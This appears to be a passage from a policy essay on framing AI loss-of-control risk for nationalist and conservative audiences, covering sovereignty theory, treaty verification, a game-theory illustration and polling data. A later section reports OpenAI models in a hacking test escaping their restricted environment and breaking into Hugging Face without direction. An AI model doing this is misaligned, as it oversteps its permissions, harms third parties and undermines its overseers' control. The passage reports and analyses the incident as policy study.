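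The best reason to expect the alliance to last is that exemptions are hard to write. The 2025 compromise failed because lawyers found that it endangered the laws it was supposed to exempt, and the framework's "generally applicable" test raises the same concern. But child-safety groups therefore have a reason to demand a better-drafted exemption, and if they get one, the groups worried about catastrophe will lose their most persuasive allies.

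### The dispute over the Kids Online Safety Act

The alliance also strengthens bills that many people on the left oppose. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn sponsors with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent features that keep minors online from harming them. A reporter for Spitfire News attended a Humans First town hall in New York in early 2026, before the group became conservative, and objected that its left-leaning supporters were helping to pass laws that Republicans would enforce. The reporter also argued that Blackburn had strongly implied that the act's true purpose was to keep children from seeing information about transgender people.

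Age checks also raise privacy concerns. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require children to get a parent's permission before opening companion-chatbot accounts. To enforce such a rule, companies may have to ask everyone for identification, and hackers have already stolen tens of thousands of people's identification records. Nearly everyone at the town hall said they feared mass surveillance. Joe Allen of Humans First dismissed the backlash over age verification when the reporter asked him about it.

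The act's sponsors reply that they are regulating products. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says that "when children are online, they are the product, and addiction is the business model," and that the act would give families tools, safeguards and transparency. In Blackburn's summary of her AI draft, the duty of care applies to the design of features that increase children's activity, not to particular opinions. The White House framework also tries to limit the loss of privacy from age checks by letting a parent vouch for a child's age.

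This answer works well for features such as endless scrolling, but less well for recommendations, where design and speech are hard to separate. Platforms must prevent harms that include mental health disorders, so a cautious company might hide lawful discussion of gender or depression if it expects an official to blame that material for a child's illness. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that some House Republican leaders also had doubts about how the act treats content, so the concern is not limited to progressives.

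## Can loss-of-control concerns serve national sovereignty?

Testing rules, limits on Big Tech and child-safety laws bind companies at home, but they cannot stop a system in another country from escaping its makers' control. The usual remedy is an international agreement, the policy that sovereignty-minded audiences like least. Some campaigners therefore argue that a nation needs such an agreement to keep governing itself. This argument can persuade people, but mainly those who already think that a catastrophe is fairly likely and that their country could catch a rival cheating on the agreement.

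### Three things a nation could lose

AI threatens different kinds of sovereignty in different ways. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four meanings of the term, three of which describe what a state might lose.

Domestic sovereignty is supreme authority within a country's own borders. It means that people accept the state's institutions and that those institutions can enforce their decisions. An AI system that nobody can shut down would undermine enforcement, because a court could order it shut down and the order would have no effect. A country could lose this kind of sovereignty to a machine its own citizens built, even if no foreign power were involved.

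Vattelian sovereignty is independence from outside authority. Michael Kratsios relied on this meaning when he rejected global governance of AI. Loss of control threatens this kind of sovereignty least directly, since a runaway AI system is not a foreign government. Dependence on foreign AI is a greater threat, because a country whose hospitals and army run on another country's models has to worry about what that country wants, even if the models obey perfectly.

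Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border. Krasner treats this as a matter of ability, not right. Nobody disputes that states have the right to keep out drugs and diseases, but many can't. Customs officers would also be unable to stop an AI system that could copy itself to a data centre in another country.

A country can keep one kind of sovereignty and lose another. Krasner's example is Somalia in the late 1990s, which could not control its borders even though no outside power was trying to run it. If nationalists guard only against foreign authority, the United States could end up in a similar position, free from control by Beijing and the United Nations but unable to switch off an AI system in Virginia.

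### Miller's appeal to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, tried to make loss of control a nationalist issue at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including Trump administration staff. Miller told the audience that superintelligence could exterminate humanity and that he put the chance well over 50%.

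He said many people find extinction too speculative or distant, so he then asked what would happen if humanity survived. He predicted the ruin of education, work, marriage and religion. On work, he compared AI to immigration. Conservatives are right to want stronger borders, he argued, but they neglect the country's "digital borders against invasion by alien intelligences". He said these systems would not be American or assimilate, would have no families or faith, and would take Americans' jobs, and that a few of them could quickly become billions.

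Most of this could happen without anyone losing control of AI. Miller expects AI tutors to teach left-wing values because their makers will train them to, and a system that replaces a clerk is doing what the employer wants. A listener who worries only about such things could be content with a conservative tutor from a friendlier company. In the first section's terms, Miller begins with translation and spends most of the talk on substitution.

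His conclusion is stronger than those middle arguments can support. He wants to shut down the development of superintelligence "globally, with extreme prejudice", through strict regulations and treaties and the will to enforce them. To win a nationalist audience over to a treaty, he calls the AI industry "aggressively globalist" and says that an American-made superintelligence would ruin everything Americans value. He needs the second claim because, without it, readers could take his talk of borders as a reason to keep foreign AI out and build a patriotic one.

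The invasion comparison also gets the direction wrong. Invaders come from abroad, but Miller himself complains that companies are growing these systems inside American data centres. What the country stands to lose first is authority at home, and no border policy restores that. (Whether Miller shares every fear he voiced is a separate dispute, about credibility.)

### What the America First agenda keeps

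The *America First AI Agenda* (2025), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, is a milder attempt. Its goal is to ensure that America leads the world in AI, and it never mentions superintelligence or loss of control, but several of its proposals resemble requests from safety campaigners. The table pairs the proposals and requests by content, which does not imply that the institute started from the safety requests and reworded them.

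| Safety request | America First wording | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making AI act as people intend | AI in high-security settings should "reliably and robustly follow commander intent" | Civilian systems; any limit on what a commander may order |
| Tests for models that deceive their overseers | Evaluations of "false, unreliable, or deceptive behavior", including "woke ideology and CCP propaganda" | A clear focus on deception that helps a model avoid control |
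| AI agents that people can correct and stop | Agents that work beside employees should be "reliable, trustworthy, and controllable" | Any obligation, because the guidance would be voluntary |
| Reports of dangerous incidents | Companies should publish "significant security incidents and system evaluations" | Little, if a model acting on its own counts as a security incident |
| A government body that tests frontier models | Congress should authorise and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Compulsory tests; loss of control as a stated subject |
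| Verified limits on every country | "Bilateral engagements with China", and a crash programme to track adversaries' AI projects | Limits on American projects |

"Commander intent" is the best translation in the table. Officers use a similar phrase for the purpose behind an order, which a good subordinate pursues even when the literal instructions no longer fit. AI researchers want much the same from a model, and a general can see the danger of a drone that completes its mission by a method nobody would have approved. The institute wants the government to fund research on this, and the results could also help civilian developers.

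But obedience to a commander protects a nation only if the commander is loyal to it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Otherwise the few people controlling it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and a coup would become much easier. A system could therefore pass the institute's test and still destroy domestic sovereignty.

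The deception tests have a different weakness. An agency could spend its whole budget checking whether chatbots repeat Chinese propaganda, which has little in common with checking whether a model hides its abilities from an examiner. Still, the wording covers both and applies to American models as well as foreign ones, so a campaigner inside the administration could use it to push for tests of hidden abilities.

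The reframing loses the most in the last row. The institute wants talks with China to ensure that Beijing does not use dangerous AI "against the homeland", and it wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to assess foreign projects and, if necessary, "take action to neutralize the threat". A reckless Chinese laboratory might count as such a threat even if it meant no harm, but an equally reckless laboratory in California would not. Beijing would have little reason to accept limits that bind only China.

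### Immigrants and mercenaries

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a better-known version of Miller's comparison in January 2026 at Davos, the annual gathering of politicians and executives that populists often attack. In his talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari warned of "AI immigrants" who will travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they will bring benefits, including AI doctors and teachers, but will also take jobs, change every country's culture and owe their loyalty to "some corporation or government across the ocean", most probably in China or the United States.

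An AI can be under a foreign company's control and still be outside the control of the country using it. Harari's comparison is therefore mainly about independence, and it illustrates that subject well. When a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, every foreign customer lost them overnight. A country that relied on those models would have learned that the US government could cut off its access.

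The comparison of AI to immigrants is much less useful as a description of loss of control. A state can admit, tax, prosecute and deport an immigrant, but it cannot usefully deport a program that anyone can download again. A developer can also change a million copies of a model with one update. The comparison also draws on the hostility that people feel towards other people. Harari said he doubted whether the usual complaints were true of all human immigrants, but Miller added no such caveat.

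Harari asked whether countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property, sue and run companies without human executives. Refusing would protect domestic authority by keeping a human answerable for every company, but it would not shut down a system that had already escaped. Refusing could also be expensive if the United States recognised them, because a country that blocked AI-run American firms might have to cut itself off from the American financial system.

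Harari told another story that fits loss of control far better. In the fifth century, by tradition, the British king Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They did so, then took over the country themselves. The king had invited them because he feared another enemy, and a government might deploy an AI system that it cannot remove for the same reason. This comparison applies more directly than an invasion does to an audience that wants to build AI faster because it fears China.

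### Arguments for middle powers

In countries that cannot hope to win an AI race, other appeals to sovereignty mostly concern ownership. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, considers Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom, although at the time people saw the price of over $500 million as a compliment. If DeepMind had stayed British, the government would have had more influence over one of the world's leading laboratories, and could have used that influence to demand caution or to speed up British AI development.

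Advocates of a ban on superintelligence argue more harshly that a middle power relying on a superpower is betting that its ally will build superintelligence first, keep control of it and respect its friends' independence. They call this the "vassal's wager". They propose instead a coalition of middle powers, which would take effect once its members held a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI chips and services with countries outside a verification system, and would escalate to isolating a country economically if it pursued more dangerous research. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

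The wager fairly describes many countries' position, and it includes loss of control, since an ally that lost control of its AI would destroy the vassal too. The proposed coalition is less convincing as a remedy, because it would have to punish the two largest economies while many of its members depend on one of them for defence. Its designers also accept that sanctions may fail once a superpower believes total victory is near.

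Forethought, which studies how societies should handle advanced AI, regards a pause as a stopgap and suggests also demanding that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Middle powers would become poorer relative to America, but their citizens could still be rich and free. This would answer the fear of American domination if other countries could check the design. But the refusal would protect nobody unless the system behaved as its designers intended, so the proposal assumes that the control problem has been solved.

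### Signing a treaty as a sovereign act

The central argument for combining sovereignty with international rules is that even complete independence cannot protect a country if an accident in a foreign laboratory can destroy it. By accepting limits that bind both countries, a government can gain some control over the foreign laboratory while giving up only a freedom that it could not safely use anyway.

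An old court case answers the objection that any such treaty surrenders sovereignty. In March 1921 the British steamship *Wimbledon*, chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal in Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for Poland. The canal's director refused to let it through, citing the neutrality orders Germany had issued in July 1920 because of the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of every nation at peace with it. Germany argued that the right to remain neutral was an essential part of sovereignty, and that a general promise about shipping could not have given that right away.

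The Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed in August 1923. The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by agreeing to the restriction. They wrote that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty", and ordered Germany to pay about 140,000 francs in compensation.

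Krasner's fourth meaning of sovereignty, international legal sovereignty, is a state's recognised standing to make agreements. It is compatible with any agreement the state enters without coercion, even one that gives up some of its independence. *Recognition: Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* (Krasner, 2013) gives the example of the European Union's members, which voluntarily accepted a court and majority voting that can bind them. So a government that signs an AI treaty is acting as a sovereign. The treaty may still be a bad bargain, and many nationalists would cite the European Union as proof that a country can sign away too much.

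The *Wimbledon* case is also an awkward precedent to cite to a nationalist. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, so its consent was hardly free. Schücking (1923), the German judge on the court, dissented. He thought the treaty could be read more narrowly, allowing a neutral Germany, as sovereign over the canal, to take measures in wartime that it could not take in normal times. An American official might well agree with him, and fear that a court would one day hold the United States to the plain words of an AI treaty in an emergency that its drafters had not imagined. The drafters could add an emergency exception or a right to withdraw, but China would have the same rights.

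Consent also limits the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to warn about superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, signatories could neither build superintelligence nor let anyone under their jurisdiction try. The agreement also provides for sanctions to stop others and, as a last resort, recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

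A signatory would have agreed to all this. A country that refused to sign could be attacked on its own soil under rules it had rejected, which no theory of consent would justify. Weak states may also have little choice about signing. Krasner recalls that the great powers recognised the Ottoman Empire's successor states only on condition that they protected their minorities. The treaty-as-sovereignty argument is therefore strongest for countries powerful enough to refuse, such as the United States.

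### Inspectors and unelected officials

Even a government willing to sign an AI treaty may object to what it requires in practice. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, says the treaty's stability depends on verifying that every party complies. Chinese inspectors might therefore want to see what happens inside American data centres, some of which do military work.

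Katzke and Futerman rely on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who concluded that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state. Agreements have the best chance when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden technology from civilian technology, and when a country has not yet integrated it into its armed forces and economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a country could keep those separate from the computers its military uses every day.

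That argument from *The Manhattan Trap* was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. The companies that aim to build superintelligence also sell earlier versions of the same systems to banks, hospitals and armies, often from the same data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* itself says that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Inspectors can use satellites to count buildings, but not to find out what a model is learning. Inspection would probably have to be more intrusive than the paper suggests, which strengthens the nationalist objection.

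A treaty does not have to create the unaccountable world regulator that some people fear. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and neither country answered to a higher authority. The United States remained free to leave, and did so in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI agreement could likewise set limits in its text and leave national authorities to enforce them.

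AI changes much faster than missiles do, so a limit on computing power written into a treaty may be out of date within a year or two. If every revision needs the Senate's consent, the treaty will fall behind. But if a committee of experts can revise the limit, American voters have handed part of their authority to people they cannot remove. A compromise would let experts propose new limits and give each government a veto, but a government that wanted to race could use its veto to keep the limits loose.

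### Would anyone cheat?

Miller answered people who worry about China by saying that America and China are racing off a cliff, and that once both realise this, "there would be no temptation to defect" from a global ban. A small example can test this claim, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are arbitrary.

Two states each choose whether to halt or to race. If both halt, each scores 0. A state that ends up leading scores 100 and one that trails scores −50. If only one state races, it leads, and if both race, each has an even chance of leading. Whenever anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both states 1,000 and cancels any gains. The expected scores are then:

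- Both race: 25 − 1025*p* for each state.
- One races while the other halts: 100 − 1100*p* for the state that races.
- One halts while the other races: −50 − 950*p* for the state that halts.

The table gives these scores, rounded, for four values of *p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both halt | Both race | Racing while the other halts | Halting while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 15 | 89 | −60 |
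| 5% | 0 | −26 | 45 | −98 |
| 10% | 0 | −78 | −10 | −145 |
| 20% | 0 | −180 | −120 | −240 |

Below about 2.4%, both states do better in a race than in a halt, so neither wants a treaty. Between about 2.4% and 9.1%, both would prefer a mutual halt, but each gains by cheating on it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 9.1%, neither state gains by cheating on a halt. However, halting alone is still worse than racing, so each state halts only if it trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that states actually face this situation with superintelligence.

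Miller is right on his own assumptions. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, a state that cheated would score −450, so neither state would be tempted. But many people think the risk is much lower, and at 5% the temptation is large. The two governments may also disagree. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing has a reason to cheat, and Washington has less reason to trust it. Miller's claim therefore assumes that campaigners have already persuaded both governments that the risk is high, which is the hardest part of their work.

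He also overlooks fear, which can start a race even when nobody is tempted. In the example, a state that puts the risk at 10% should halt only if it is at least 87% sure that the other will. If it puts the risk at 20%, it needs to be only 33% sure, and at a 50% risk, about 8% sure. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification can be far from perfect when the danger is great enough, but at a 10% risk it would have to be very good.

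Inspection can also help when cheating is tempting. Suppose the risk is 5% and inspectors sometimes discover a secret project early enough for the other state to join the race on equal terms. A state that cheats then scores −26 if inspectors find the project in time and 45 if they don't, so cheating stops being worthwhile once they find about 63% of such projects. The objection that China will cheat is therefore more a reason for stricter inspection than proof that no treaty can work. Unfortunately, sovereignty-minded officials were already reluctant to accept strict inspection.

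The thresholds depend heavily on the scores. A state that valued leading at 200 instead of 100 would be tempted to cheat as long as the risk was below about 17%. The example also assumes that a lone racer runs the same risk as two competitors. If a lone racer could take more time and care, cheating would be more attractive than the table shows.

### Leading as the better defence

The America First Policy Institute makes a serious argument in reply, warning that if China leads in AI, America could become completely dependent on the Chinese Communist Party for systems that its economy and defence need. A country in that position would still hold its own elections but would lose much of its independence. On this view, a treaty that slows American AI development is the real threat to sovereignty, particularly if China signs it and continues development in secret.

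Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, show why a government might accept this argument even if it took extinction seriously. They imagine that America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, they will build superintelligence. In the two-state example, such a state would score trailing as −1,000. At a 20% risk, it would then have to be 79% sure that the other side would halt before halting itself, up from 33%. Campaigners who stress the horror of Chinese domination to make conservatives care about AI may make a halt harder to reach.

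They argue that the case for racing undermines itself. Racing is necessary only if superintelligence brings a sudden military advantage large enough to defeat a nuclear power. If the advantage came gradually, rivals could keep up and no state would need to win. But a sudden, overwhelming advantage gives rivals a strong reason to attack the project before it is complete, and a system that powerful could destroy the country that built it if something goes wrong. Even if the state survives both dangers, the few citizens who control the system would still be a threat to it.

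This is a good answer to anyone who wants to race for superintelligence, but it does not refute the institute's agenda of leading in AI generally. Katzke and Futerman accept that America could keep a broad technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A nationalist could hold that the United States should compete in chips, medicine, weapons and ordinary commercial models, while agreeing with China that neither country will build a system that nobody knows how to control. The hard part is separating the commercial models from the forbidden project, because the same companies are working on both.

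## What polls and message tests on AI show

Most Republicans already agree that Congress should guard against losing control of AI, so campaigners don't have to hide that concern to be heard. Getting people to act on it is harder. When Americans choose between messages, they put the one about extinction last, and many who fear AI still don't want to fall behind China. In the one large experiment that followed up with participants about two months later, the messages no longer had any effect.

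### Asking about control directly

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people volunteer to join. It found that 84% agreed that losing control of increasingly powerful AI is a serious risk that Congress should address (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026), including 82% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

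Those figures are probably too high. People tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, and this one came without an opposing argument. It also combined two claims, so a voter who doubted the danger but wanted Congress to watch the industry had no accurate answer. The institute also has an interest in the result, since much of its work concerns loss of control, but it published the full wording.

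Most of its other policy questions gave arguments on both sides or asked respondents to choose between two policies. Only the first two rows of the table come from questions that did neither.

| Position (% in favour) | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 87 | 82 | 82 |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it | 84 | 83 | 79 |
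| Mandatory safety standards, not "no regulation" | 82 | 77 | 74 |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72 | 72 | 69 |
| Government tests for national-security risks | 56 | 65 | 56 |
| Safety standards led by government, not companies | 67 | 61 | 57 |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, not "no regulation" | 73 | 56 | 60 |

Across eight questions about federal oversight, total support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The 78% figure is the least informative because few voters would find the "no regulation" option attractive. It would have made users responsible for all illegal activity and put no new duties on developers. Republican support on the same questions ranged from 61% to 77%, so a majority of Republicans favored oversight despite every counterargument the institute offered.

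The institute calls party differences negligible and says the widest is an 11-point gap on export controls, but its own figures show a 17-point gap on the temporary ban. The sample included about 339 Republicans, so each Republican figure could be off by roughly seven points. The five-point gap on loss of control may therefore be due to chance, but the gap on the ban probably isn't.

Other pollsters found similar levels of fear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarises a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

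Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Misuse is therefore the easier fear to start from, but a third of respondents already worry more about AI acting on its own.

Most Republicans still prioritized AI safety after Trump called AI risk a hoax. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, just after he made the remark. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation and 18% did the opposite. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. This matters to campaigners because the unsure voters could still come to support his AI policy.

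### When caution has a price

Support for caution depends on the trade-off stated in the question. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose careful development, to manage risks to the United States, over rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

Politico's pollsters asked about a different downside of slowing AI, which was potentially falling behind. Respondents were split on whether this was acceptable, and Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on keeping the lead. Different pollsters asked these questions months apart, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it suggests that Americans accept slower AI more readily than losing the lead. Appealing to rivalry with China is therefore a risky way to get conservatives'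 attention.

National-security language may gain less support among Republicans than campaigners expect. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 65% of Republicans supported testing for national-security risks, and 66% supported a formal safety review justified only on public-safety grounds. Among Democrats, the figures were 56% and 64%. The two questions differ in other ways, so the security label may not explain Democrats' lower support for testing, but there is no sign that it raised Republican support.

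The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns on the effects of technology on families, polled 1,000 Americans with YouGov on 7 May 2026. Its write-up, *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported vetting AI systems before release. The question presented vetting as a White House proposal, so some Trump voters may have been supporting Trump rather than the policy.

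In the next question, which did not mention the White House, 88% of voters wanted tests for national security and 87% wanted tests for effects on children and families, with equal support from Trump and Harris voters. Majorities also favoured testing for each of 11 listed harms. Such questions cannot show how the frames rank, because a respondent can say yes to all of them.

### Why extinction came last

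The Seismic Foundation and its partners, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 (Trippenbach et al.). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times and so saw a typical message about three times.

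Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children, and messages about weapons did modestly well. Respondents more often picked the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk ranked last. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six.

This kind of test measures how messages compare with one another, so some must rank low even if nobody disagrees with them. Someone who found all 18 messages convincing would still have had to name a least compelling one 15 times. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about loss-of-control scenarios. Campaigners can therefore use the ranking to decide what to put first in a short advertisement, but it is much weaker evidence for leaving extinction out of a longer argument.

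The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so a campaigner takes little risk by writing an average one. Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which is the best evidence that one version of the security frame suits a sovereignty-minded audience. However, these messages concern misuse, and the weapons theme ranked below jobs and children overall.

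Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded which messages people chose, not whether they took either action. They also ran the study nine months before the public learned that AI models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, so extinction may seem less remote now than it did then.

### Jobs and petitions

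Jobs may not be the best subject for a campaign, even though they ranked first. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about work but rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political issue. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested stories about jobs in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, they randomly assigned participants to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or no statement. They then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and offered them a choice of three real petitions on Change.org.

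Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country, so a pessimistic message about jobs should work about as well on conservatives as on anyone else. The pessimistic statement also led people to mention job losses more often, mostly among those who had started out optimistic about how automation and AI would affect jobs.

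About 45% of people who read no statement said they would sign a petition. Reading the pessimistic statement made no significant difference, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", therefore fits only the optimistic and balanced statements, which a safety campaigner is less likely to use. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign on the website.

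About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views. Reading one text once is a weak treatment, and a real campaign would repeat its message. Trump's election win and the fall of the German government in the meantime may also have affected the participants' views. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a single advertisement about jobs wins lasting supporters whom campaigners can later persuade to care about loss of control.

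### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 campaigners gained a real incident to cite. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment with limited internet access. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the models, trying to succeed in the test, found a way onto the open internet and, with no person directing the attack, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

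OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. In a letter to Trump nine days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates called it a "warning shot" and asked for an investigation with independent auditors. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but the models pursued a goal by a method their makers had tried to prevent, which is the basic problem behind the fear of losing control.

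The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk using dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show which lines they like. On 28 and 29 July, groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

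For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. This casts doubt on how well one of Bernie Sanders's main arguments, that the companies' own leaders admit the danger, persuades conservatives. They may discount the admission because of who makes it, but they don't need to trust anyone's forecast to take a break-in seriously.

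The evidence is thin, however. Engagious gives no scores, group sizes or sponsor. Between rounds, it also replaced the script's claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. And a few focus groups do not represent conservatives in general, particularly when participants hear one another's reactions.

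The second round also prompted participants to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such stories make an AI takeover look like fantasy. Engagious suggests that the films gave people a familiar reference point, which is plausible when they are paired with a real case.

Films can still leave people thinking that AI is dangerous only if it is conscious. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) suggests that a short definition of AI can help. The project involved 8,255 Americans, most of them in three survey experiments in 2022 and 2023. The experiments tested messages about bias in AI, so they don't show which frames work best for catastrophic risk. In a pilot survey of 250 people, some began by describing AI as a sentient, autonomous entity. Reading a one-sentence definition of AI as a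 process for finding patterns in data improved their understanding, and the two most effective definitions made them focus less on sentience. Campaigners can make this correction without weakening their case, since OpenAI's models did not have to be conscious to break into a company.

The news alone did not cause a visible surge in national concern. YouGov (2026) found at the turn of June that 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Just after the incident became public, YouGov found 56%. Among all Americans the figure was 63%, compared with 71% on a similar question in early May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll published in October.

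Some of the fall among Republicans may be chance, because party subgroups are small. The polls are also consistent with the dial tests. If most people had not heard of the incident, it could hardly have changed their minds. It may persuade conservatives only when somebody explains it to them.

### Distrust of the companies

Conservatives' indifference to the executives' warnings fits a wider distrust, as Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 people after Trump's December 2025 order, in a national sample and in six states, five of which usually vote Republican. Its report, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, shows that voters agreed more with Senator Josh Hawley's view of AI as a threat, and with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people must design it for the human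 good, than with investor Marc Andreessen's claim that it may be one of the best things people have ever produced.

This shows which statements voters prefer, not whether hearing Hawley changes their minds. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026), but Republicans are the most trusting political group. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, slightly more than chose state governments or Congress.

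An attack on Big Tech may therefore excite populists who already dislike the industry without winning over other Republicans. None of these message tests measured the effect of that attack on its own. The closest theme in Seismic's test was inequality, which ranked low and appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

### Rules beyond the border

Nationalists seem less hostile to international rules than Michael Kratsios is. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked each person to choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI, shown in nine pairs. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.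 This let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered without asking about it directly.

Safety mattered most, and a proposal aimed at it was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. People also preferred international rules to national ones, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong. Lundgren and Tallberg had earlier asked respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who disagreed had essentially no preference for international over national rules.

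On average, these nationalists neither favored nor rejected a proposal because it was international. But the result pools seven countries, so it doesn't show how American nationalists in particular responded, although Americans as a whole also had no clear preference. The proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not with systems escaping control. Respondents also saw only the words "international level", with no mention of inspectors, a treaty text or the United Nations, any of which might have put a nationalist off.

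The AI Policy Institute asked Americans a more realistic question, which included the argument that China would continue without restrictions. Republicans still supported shared international safety standards by 49% to 33%, though this support was far lower than their support for domestic testing.

Some conservative men in the Engagious groups raised the same objection themselves, fearing that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so they seem to have objected only to one-sided restraint. The groups were too small to show how common this view is, but it gives campaigners a reason to centre the proposal on reciprocity, where an older pitch might have stressed global cooperation.

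### State laws

Voters are much clearer about preemption. In the AI Policy Institute survey, half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules. Only 16% of voters, and even among Republicans only 20%, would bar states from regulating AI.
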